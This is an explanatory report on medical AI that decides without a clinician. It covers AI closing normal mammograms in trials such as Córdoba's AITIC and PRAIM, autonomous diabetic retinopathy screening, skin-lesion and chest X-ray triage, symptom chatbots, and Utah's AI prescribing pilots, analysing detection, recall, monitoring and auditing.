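If an AI closes a case, no clinician can wrongly overrule it or catch its mistakes. In partial automation, the AI closes only the cases where it is most confident. Researchers have studied this approach most in breast screening. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that tested it on past mammograms. Women with low AI scores were assigned to a "no radiologist" stream. Women with high scores whom two radiologists had cleared were assigned to another stream for extra imaging, such as MRI. The results suggested that AI could halve radiologists' workload.

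### From score to recall

The details vary between programmes, but the workflow has five steps.

1. The software gives each mammogram a score for how suspicious it looks.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the software closes the examination and the woman receives a normal result.
3. Otherwise, one or two radiologists read the mammogram, with or without seeing the AI's output.
4. If a reader suspects cancer, radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman. This consensus discussion is a form of arbitration.
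5. A woman who is recalled has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy.

If the software fails to close a normal mammogram, radiologists spend time on it needlessly. Closing one that shows cancer is much worse, so programmes set the threshold low and accept that radiologists will still read many normal mammograms.

Closing a mammogram cannot increase the number of cancers found, because it only prevents recalls that radiologists would otherwise have made. Most of those recalls would be false alarms, but a few would find cancers. If a workflow that closes cases finds more cancers than double reading, the extra detections must come from another part of the workflow.

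### An AI that is worse overall can still help

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version of Vara's software on past mammograms from two German sites that had supplied none of its training data. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

The software closed mammograms that scored below a lower threshold. If a mammogram scored above an upper threshold and the radiologist cleared it, a "safety net" warned the radiologist to look again. For mammograms in between, the radiologist decided without help. The researchers simulated this workflow using radiologists' original decisions.

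The last two columns of the table apply the results to 100,000 women, of whom 600 have a cancer that double reading would find.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 523 | about 6,560 |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 508 | about 8,650 |
| AI and radiologist divide the cases | 89.8% | 94.3% | 539 | about 5,670 |

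On both measures, the AI alone did worse than the radiologist, but dividing the cases between them did better than either alone. The AI's AUC was 0.951 across all mammograms but 0.982 on those where it was confident, and on these it did better than the radiologists. The case for partial automation therefore does not depend on premise 1.

The safety net accounted for the extra cancers found, because letting AI close mammograms could only cause cancers to be missed. The number missed depends on the lower threshold. Leibig and colleagues tried several thresholds, choosing each so that a given share of cancers in a separate set of mammograms would fall below it. The table applies these shares to 600 cancers among 100,000 women, as before, on the assumption that they would hold in practice.

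| Share of cancers closed | Share of mammograms closed | Cancers closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5% | 6 |
| 2% | 53.1% | 12 |
| 3% | 63.0% | 18 |
| 5% | 73.8% | 30 |

With each further step in the threshold, AI closes fewer additional mammograms for each additional cancer it misses. The first 44,500 mammograms contain about one cancer per 7,400, while the 10,800 between the last two thresholds contain one per 900. The results in the first table use the 3% threshold. A single radiologist would also have missed some of the cancers in the mammograms AI closed.

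The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every safety-net warning, which made the workflow look better. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of a later version in use, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw. The simulation also included only cancers that screening had found, which put the AI at a disadvantage.

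### An AI in place of both first readers

A Stockholm hospital tested a more radical division of work in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and an AI from the South Korean company Lunit independently judged the screening mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

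This design let the researchers work out what would have happened with different first readers. The table scales the results to 100,000 women, using the researchers' cancer counts and the recall rates in Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 450 | 2,930 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 470 | 2,800 |
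| The AI only | 443 | 1,550 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 484 | 3,090 |

With the AI as the only first reader, the programme would have found almost as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. The small difference in cancers found could be due to chance. The study's noninferiority margin was generous, allowing a 15% loss in cancers detected, but the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 7%.

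The AI and the two radiologists detected similar numbers of cancers, but not always in the same women. Of the 269 cancers found in the study, the AI failed to flag 23 and the radiologists failed to flag 19. If the AI had been the only first reader, 23 women would have had their cancers missed, while 19 others would have had cancers detected that the radiologists did not flag.

The researchers call this arrangement single reading by AI, but two radiologists still discussed every mammogram that the AI flagged. In effect, the AI closed all the others. Across the whole study, radiologists recalled only 1,716 of the 6,002 women whom at least one reader had flagged. *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading* (Hall, 2023) reports that one radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists did, but that the discussions led to 4% fewer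 recalls. A programme that recalled every woman the AI flagged could not expect such a low recall rate.

The radiologists in these discussions also saw the AI's scores and marks, even for mammograms that only a radiologist had flagged. The results for "two radiologists" therefore include some help from AI. Women whose mammograms were not flagged had no further tests, so the study could compare the arrangements but not measure the sensitivity of any of them.

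### The Córdoba trial

The most direct test of letting AI close normal mammograms is the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. The AI software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10.

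Every examination went through both arms of the study. In the standard arm, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI arm, the software closed it if the AI score was 7 or lower, and otherwise two radiologists read it with the AI's help. Because of the standard arm, no woman depended on the software alone, and the researchers could identify cancers in examinations the software had closed.

The software closed 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for the radiologists, which reduced their readings by 63.6%. Radiologists found 228 cancers in the AI arm (7.3 per 1,000 women) and 198 in the standard arm (6.3 per 1,000). The recall rate was 5.5% in the AI arm and 4.8% in the standard arm. For 100,000 women, the results would be as follows:

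| | Double reading | AI closes, radiologists read the rest with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 200,000 | about 72,700 |
| Cancers found | 633 | 728 |
| Women recalled | about 4,800 | about 5,500 |
| False alarms | about 4,160 | about 4,780 |

The AI arm of the trial had 30 more detected cancers and about 190 more false alarms, or six to seven for each extra cancer. About 13% of the women recalled in each arm had cancer, so the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as the usual ones.

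Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the increase in recalls met the researchers' criterion for noninferiority. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, report that it did. OncoDaily reports that it did not, and the arithmetic supports OncoDaily. The criterion allowed a relative increase of 5%, and recall rose by 14.8%, which exceeds the limit whether or not the increase is statistically significant. The trial's registration, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists noninferior recall as part of the hypothesis, along with noninferior detection and a workload reduction of more than 50%. The trial achieved the other two aims, and its detection rate was significantly higher.

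The results also differed by type of image. Of the women, 17,333 had ordinary two-dimensional (2D) mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional (3D) technique that shows the breast in thin slices. Cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points with 2D images, but neither changed much with 3D images. The workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, 62.1% with 2D and 65.5% with 3D. A programme that uses 3D images should therefore expect to save work, but not necessarily to find more cancers.

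### What closing cases did on its own

In the AI arm, AI closed the low-scoring examinations and helped radiologists read the others. The cancer counts make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by standard double reading | 198 |
| Lost because the software closed the examination | −11 |
| Lost when radiologists read with the AI's help | −13 |
| Gained when radiologists read with the AI's help | +54 |
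| Found in the AI arm | 228 |

Closing examinations meant missing 11 cancers, while the AI's help with the rest led radiologists to find a net 41 more. If radiologists had read the remaining examinations as they did without AI, the number of cancers detected would have fallen from 198 to 187. That 5.6% drop would have exceeded the trial's 5% margin for detection. The extra recalls must also have come from the AI's help, since closing examinations can only prevent recalls.

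*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's developer ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The 11 exclude 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the software, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI arm. The article also reports that in 91% of the missed cases, apparently 10 of the 11, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. A programme with a single reader would probably have missed about half of those anyway.

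If the gain comes from the AI's help, a programme could have radiologists read every mammogram with AI and perhaps find the 11 cancers as well. But that would have required 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer, compared with about 316 per cancer in standard double reading. If a shortage of radiologists keeps a programme from inviting more women, radiologists could find many more than 11 cancers by spending the same time on new women. Plainly normal mammograms are quicker to read than most, so the difference in time is smaller than the difference in readings, but it is unlikely to disappear.

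A programme with enough radiologists has less to gain from letting AI close examinations. Its patients would benefit mainly from fewer false alarms, and they would have to weigh that against the cancers missed as a result.

Nine of the 11 cancers in the closed mammograms were in 3D examinations, although fewer than half the women had one. That is about 64 cancers per 100,000 women screened with 3D images and 12 per 100,000 screened with 2D. The numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. Radiologists may be better than this version of the software at detecting faint cancers in 3D images.

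Other studies of 3D images had mixed results. Sossavi and colleagues describe a simulation from Malmö, Sweden, in which software closed about half the examinations and two radiologists read the rest. Detection fell from 8.6 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall fell from 3.6% to 2.8%. Both should fall when software closes examinations and radiologists get no help with the others. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, in which a similar workflow could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. That is about half the share missed in Córdoba, with slightly more work saved.

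Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies in which AI sorted examinations for radiologists. Detection was about the same as with conventional reading, and recall was 11% lower. But most of the studies were simulations on past mammograms, and in one, the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist read every examination. The pooled result is therefore only indirect evidence about closing mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

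### PRAIM and the mammograms marked normal

The largest study of Vara's software, PRAIM by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software marked 57% of the mammograms as normal, but radiologists read those too. When at least one of the two readers used the AI-supported viewer, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. The recall rates were similar, at 3.7% and 3.8%.

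The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI-supported viewer. Some preferred it for mammograms already marked normal and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically and their result held up in several checks, but such a correction is less reliable than random assignment.

The researchers also modelled the results if radiologists had not read the mammograms marked normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recall would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Leaving those mammograms unread would therefore have missed few additional cancers and prevented many false alarms.

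Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the software had marked normal, and 45 of them had cancer. Letting the software close those mammograms would have missed the 45 cancers and spared 3,022 women without cancer a recall, or about 67 for each cancer missed. Per 100,000 women screened, that is about 10 missed cancers and 650 avoided false alarms. In Córdoba, closing mammograms this way missed about 35 cancers per 100,000 women, although the software, images and threshold were different.

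The count of 45 may understate the software's mistakes. Radiologists found 23 cancers per 100,000 mammograms marked normal when neither radiologist used the AI-supported viewer, and 13 when at least one did. Automation bias may explain the difference, since half of the readings of these mammograms in the AI group took 16 seconds or less. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, and the numbers of cancers, 25 and 20, are small. But if automation bias is the cause, having a radiologist check the AI's normal results protects women less than it appears to.

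### What Vara's certificate permits

The certificate that Vara (2026) announced in September covers only organised screening and puts the software in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. National guidelines, not the certificate, determine whether programmes let the software close mammograms. Vara says in its own commentary that it does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

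The certificate requires only one radiologist for the examinations that the software does not close, so a programme that uses two readers could drop to none for some women and one for the others. Neither PRAIM nor the Córdoba trial tested that combination. The simulation by Leibig and colleagues comes closest, but its comparator was a single radiologist, not double reading.

The Next Web points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites as an important part of its evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not the mode that the certificate allows. The modelled scenario only partly closes this gap, because it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did when the normal ones were mixed in. Removing the mammograms marked normal would raise the share with a detectable cancer among the rest from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. Radiologists might then become more alert, or they might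 recall more women, and only a study that actually removes the normal mammograms can show which.

Transpara has been tested in a prospective trial of closing cases, but ScreenPoint Medical notes that the software's certificate does not cover autonomous use. Vara's software is allowed to close cases, although radiologists read every mammogram in its main study. The Córdoba results may not hold for Vara, because the share of cancers that fall below the threshold depends on the software.

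Some women need a clinician to read their mammograms instead of the software. The Stockholm study excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. The Córdoba trial also excluded these women, as well as women with signs or symptoms of cancer. Women sometimes mention a new lump when they come for screening, but software that analyzes only the images does not receive that information. Staff therefore have to ask about symptoms and be able to stop the software from closing the case.

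Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON, the monitoring system that can return a site to full reading by radiologists. ATMON tracks detection and recall, sets each site's operating point, and checks for changes in the mammography machines and faults in the software. Neither of Vara's announcements gives the limits that trigger a return to full reading. Those limits determine how many women a fault could affect before the system responds.

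Returning to full reading also requires radiologists with time to do it. At the rates in the Córdoba trial, the number of readings by radiologists would rise from about 73,000 to 200,000 per 100,000 women. A programme that had adopted the software because it was short of radiologists might have to postpone screenings or delay results. It would need an agreement with neighbouring sites, or some other reserve of radiologists, before it let the software close cases.

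### Why missed cancers surface late

Monitoring can quickly reveal that software is flagging too many women, as it did when Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system in London. A fault that makes the software close too many mammograms should show up in the same way.

Sites would find it much harder to notice the software closing the wrong mammograms. Suppose a site screens 24,000 women a year, roughly typical of PRAIM, and finds about 150 cancers. A new mammography machine then processes images in a way that hides one kind of tumour from the software, and the software starts closing 8% of the mammograms that show cancer. The site would find 12 fewer cancers a year. But the yearly total often varies by 12 or more by chance, so the site could not spot the problem from its detection rate. The share of mammograms closed would hardly change either.

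The missed cancers would appear only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening, two years later in Germany and Spain. Some cancers found after a closed mammogram grew between screenings, and others were invisible on the earlier images, so the software did not necessarily make a mistake. Closing the mammogram made a difference only if a radiologist would have recalled the woman, and judging that requires a radiologist to review the old images. That review is unreliable because a faint shadow is easier to see once the radiologist knows that a cancer developed there.

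The researchers behind the Córdoba trial recommend automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme leaves mammograms unread by radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The quality checks matter because radiologists also notice when an image is blurred or part of the breast is missing. If software closed such a mammogram, a woman could get a normal result even though the image could not have shown her tumour.

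### Auditing closed cases

A programme can find some mistakes sooner by having radiologists read a sample of the closed mammograms, but very few of these will show cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the mammograms marked normal. If the site in the example closed 14,400 mammograms a year and audited a random 5%, radiologists would read 720 a year and find a cancer about once every eight years.

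If an audit of 720 mammograms found no missed cancers, the software could still plausibly be missing a cancer in as many as one in 240, which is 24 times the rate in PRAIM. That limit comes from a common rule of thumb that if a sample of *n* cases contains no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The audit could show that the software was better than closing mammograms at random, which would miss a cancer in about one in 160, but not much more.

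Pooling the audits of many sites works better. Vara reports that its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If the software closed 60% of them and radiologists audited 5% of those, they would read about 90,000 mammograms a year and, at PRAIM's rate, find about 15 cancers. If the software began missing twice as many cancers, they would find about 31, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. With one reader per mammogram, the audit would use only 2.5% of the readings saved by letting the software close mammograms.

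A national audit could still overlook a fault at one site, so sites could audit much more when a fault is most likely, for example by having radiologists read every mammogram for several weeks after a new machine is installed or the software is updated. Sites could also run old mammograms with known cancers through each new version of the software before using it. This takes almost no radiologist time, but it would not reveal a problem with a new machine, because the old images come from earlier machines.

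Radiologists would find more cancers per reading if they concentrated on mammograms that scored just below the threshold. Across the thresholds that Leibig and colleagues tested, the highest-scoring group of closed mammograms contained about eight times as many cancers per mammogram as the lowest-scoring group. But an audit of borderline scores would miss cancers in mammograms that the software confidently rates as normal, a mistake it would make if it cannot recognise an unusual tumour. Programmes therefore also need to check a random sample of the closed mammograms.

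Radiologists who know they are auditing a mammogram that the software has already closed may read it quickly and agree, as some may have done in PRAIM. Programmes can avoid this by mixing the audited mammograms, unlabelled, into the ordinary reading list. If radiologists read them when they are new, and not at the end of the year, any woman whose cancer the audit finds can be recalled within days.

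## Systems that decide without a clinician outside breast screening

Software that decides on a mammogram by itself replaces a radiologist who would otherwise have read it, but many people with diabetes have no clinician checking their eyes. Diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina, often causes no symptoms until it threatens a person's sight, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

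### Eye examinations in primary care

The system in that trial was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. In 2018 it became the first medical AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images or the result.

A member of the clinic's staff takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks their quality and, if necessary, prompts the operator to retake them or widen the patient's pupils with drops. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no result. Otherwise, a second algorithm looks for signs of retinopathy, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye doctor. If it doesn't, the patient returns for routine screening, normally a year later.

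The software decides only whether a patient needs to see an eye doctor, who then examines the patient and chooses any treatment. It is authorised for adults aged 22 or over who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist centre graded them. The table covers the 819 people with complete results.

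| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The researchers had recruited extra people who were likely to have the disease. After adjusting for this, they estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where experts had set the reference standard from the same images that the software used.

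The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. Most of the cases it missed were less advanced.

The trial did not compare the AI with clinicians, so it does not show which detects retinopathy better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same standard. Those doctors examined different patients, but the figures give little reason to think that the software is worse than an ordinary eye examination at detecting retinopathy. An eye doctor would also look for other diseases. The software cleared six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, neither of which it is designed to detect.

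### The argument from access

If the alternative is no examination, an AI can help patients without being better than a clinician. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomised trial, ACCESS, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. The 164 participants were aged 8 to 21 and had diabetes. One group had an AI examination during a clinic visit. The other received a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

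Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. The AI test has the advantage of needing no separate appointment. Staff took the photographs while patients were already in the clinic, so the 100% completion rate is unsurprising.

The AI flagged 25 of the 81. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 had retinopathy and 15 did not. Sixteen of the 25 saw an eye doctor within six months.

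About as many people saw an eye doctor in the AI group (16) as in the referral group (18). None of the 18 had retinopathy, but in the AI group about six of the 10 people who had it saw a doctor, if those with and without the disease were equally likely to attend. The trial was too small to measure any effect on sight, and the FDA has not cleared the software for people this young.

Other studies have found a similar effect on attendance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend an eye appointment after AI screening as under existing arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Attendance rose most where it had been lowest. But the results varied widely, and some programmes also phoned patients or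 sent them reminders. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports a newer trial in which AI-supported screening almost doubled attendance at specialist follow-up.

The share of ill people who reach an eye doctor depends on how many are screened, how many of those screened are flagged by the test, and how many of those flagged attend. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy and that a specialist would miss none of them. The table uses the 87.2% sensitivity from the adult trial and two attendance rates from the studies that Leigh and colleagues pooled.

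| Arrangement | Ill people who see an eye doctor |
|---|---|
| Everyone is referred and 22% attend | 53 |
| Everyone is referred and 50% attend | 120 |
| AI screens everyone and 64% of those flagged attend | 134 |
| AI screens everyone and 35.5% of those flagged attend | 74 |

If only 22% of patients would have gone to an eye doctor without the AI, it is a large improvement even with poor follow-up. If half would have gone, the AI helps only when most of the people it flags keep their appointments. The 35.5% follow-up rate probably understates attendance, because the American study it comes from counted only visits to one university's eye institute within 90 days. Even so, a clinic that bought the software and neglected follow-up could leave its patients worse off.

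A clinic could also sometimes provide access without removing the clinician, by taking the same photographs and sending them to a person elsewhere for grading. Wolf and colleagues did not test this and say that future studies should. Leigh and colleagues describe a trial in Rwanda that helps to isolate the effect of the AI's speed. The AI examined everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned people with signs of retinopathy to hear the result at once or after a human grader had finished, three to five days later. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told later. The difference was only just statistically significant. If it is real, an immediate result brings in about 12 more of every 100 people who need an appointment, which is useful but much less than the difference between screening and no screening.

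### Results in routine use

At Johns Hopkins, the AI appears to have reached patients whom ordinary referral often misses. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) covers patients who came to the university's eye institute. Of the 393 whom the AI had referred, 64.9% were African American, compared with 44.4% of the 3,352 whom primary care doctors had referred, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other patient characteristics, but they call the analysis exploratory, and the clinics did not assign patients to the AI at random. The study's lead researcher says the effect on long-term vision is still unknown. Abràmoff, who co-authored this study, ACCESS and the 2018 trial, is a director of and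 investor in Digital Diagnostics, which sells the software.

Poor photographs are a bigger problem in ordinary clinics than they were in the 2018 trial, where the software could not give a result for 4% of people. In three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues pooled, 29.4%, 35.0% and 58.3% of images were unusable. Two of the three did not use drops to widen the pupils, and the third used them for only part of the study.

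Clinics cannot safely send patients home when their photographs are too poor for the software to give a result. In the 2018 trial, 10 of the 33 such patients had more than mild retinopathy. But if clinics refer these patients, referrals rise with the share who get no result. If the software gave no result for 4% of 1,000 patients, and the trial's other rates held, the clinic would refer about 310 people. With no result for 35%, it would refer about 530, so the AI would spare fewer than half of the patients a visit to an eye doctor.

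Accuracy also varies between systems and places. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) describes a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which EyeArt, another FDA-cleared system, had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* found that a system that works offline had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7% in Liberia, among people with at least one usable photograph. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found lower sensitivity for a system in an Indian public clinic. It detected 78.9% of cases of retinopathy that needed referral but only 26.5% (about nine of 34 affected eyes) of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy detailed vision.

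Few American patients had received an AI eye examination by the end of 2023. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that, in the records of almost 5 million people with diabetes, AI accounted for 2.2% of eye imaging cases from 2021 to 2023. Its use stayed at about 58 per 100,000 patients while conventional remote imaging nearly tripled. One likely reason is low payment. Eyes On Eyecare puts the average payment for an AI examination in 2023 at about $40, which has to cover the camera and connecting the software to the clinic's records. Use may have grown since. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore, though that does not show how many patients they examine with it.

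### Where people already grade the images

AI could do much less to widen access to diabetic eye screening in England. The national programme screened 82.7% of the people it invited in 2017–18, and up to three trained graders judge each person's photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. AI would replace a working service, so it would have to match the graders' accuracy or save enough of their time to justify any loss of accuracy.

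Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight systems, all certified in Europe, on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, compared with 96.4% for the first human grader. They detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of all retinopathy that needed referral. The systems differed far more in their false alarms, wrongly flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy.

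In this programme, a false alarm from the AI would take up a grader's time, because a person would look at every flagged case before anyone referred the patient. England screens 2.2 million people each year, and the best system would close about 1.7 million of those cases and the worst about 572,000. Graders would also check some of the closed cases. Breast screening divides the work in the same way, and there too it is hard to find rare mistakes among the cases the software closes.

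Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used automated triage since 2011. As of May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading for diabetic eye screening (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It had opened a consultation because new evidence suggested that some systems were as effective as human graders, according to AOP's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026).

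### Skin lesions and normal chest X-rays

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in NHS patients whom a general practitioner has urgently referred for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, and DERM classifies the image. Hospitals that use DERM autonomously can discharge a patient without a dermatologist's assessment if it classifies the lesion as benign. Dermatologists assess all other lesions, including those DERM cannot judge.

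Mistakenly discharging a patient with melanoma may be harder to correct than missing a cancer in breast screening. A woman whose cancer is missed on a mammogram has another appointment in two or three years, but the discharged patient has to notice a change and seek help again after being told the lesion was harmless.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, conditionally recommended DERM in 2025, allowing hospitals to use it for three years while they collect more evidence. There was little evidence on black and brown skin, and NICE also wanted to know how DERM compares with remote assessment of photographs by dermatologists, which can spare patients a hospital visit too.

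ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays that it rates as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three specialist radiologists provided the reference standard.

| | X-rays | Closed by the software |
|---|---|---|
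| Normal | 429 | 120 |
| Abnormal | 1,100 | 10 |
| Abnormal with a critical finding | 617 | 1 |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. The software missed 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays and one of the 617 with a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, but this comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays.

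ChestLink closed only 130 X-rays, or 8.5%, and about one in 13 of those was abnormal. Both figures reflect how ill these patients were. If the error rates were the same among 1,000 outpatients, 100 of whom had an abnormal X-ray, ChestLink would close about 250 X-rays and be wrong about one. It is therefore likely to be safer and more useful in a clinic where most X-rays are normal than in a hospital where most are abnormal, provided that abnormalities are no harder to see in healthier patients.

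### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

Unlike an AI that reads photographs, one that judges symptoms has to get its evidence from the patient, which is usually part of the clinician's job.

AMIE, a research system from Google, diagnosed cases more accurately than primary care physicians in a study with trained actors. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), the actors played patients in 159 cases and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 physicians by text chat, without knowing which. Specialists rated AMIE's consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated them higher on 25 of 26. But physicians rarely see patients by text chat, and an actor who has learned a case will probably describe it more clearly than someone who is ill and frightened.

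Members of the public did much worse with ordinary chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

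| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the written case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the 2026 argument for AI alone, object that the participants were relaying someone else's case. A person with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly and can answer questions that a written description doesn't cover. Participants often left out important details, and people describing their own symptoms might leave out fewer. The objection is a good reason not to treat 34.5% as an estimate of how real patients would do.

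The participants were working from someone else's case, but that explains only part of the result. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the participants named one. About half of the failures therefore came after the chatbot had given a right answer, when people had to pick it out from the other suggestions. Being the patient would not obviously help with that. The control group was also working from someone else's case and did just as well without a chatbot.

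AMIE's actors were also relaying someone else's case, so if that made the chatbot study uninformative, it would also undermine one of the most impressive results in favour of AI. The results more likely differed because the actors knew their cases thoroughly and Google had trained AMIE to take a medical history, while the public used general-purpose chatbots that left them to decide what to mention. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a study with real patients can show how much that helps. Until then, a chatbot's score on written cases is poor evidence of how well patients would do if they consulted it instead of a doctor.

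### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing AI that prescribes, which goes beyond detection but shows how a regulator can gradually remove clinicians from decisions. The state first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, after a clinician had diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. A second pilot, begun in October 2026, lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

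Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they take effect. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

These stages would reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. By the rule of thumb used for audits of closed mammograms, if 100 prescriptions contained no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but 500 reviews would be far too few for an AI that rules out cancer. The reviews would also prove little if automation bias led the physicians to approve whatever the AI proposed.

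### What these systems have in common

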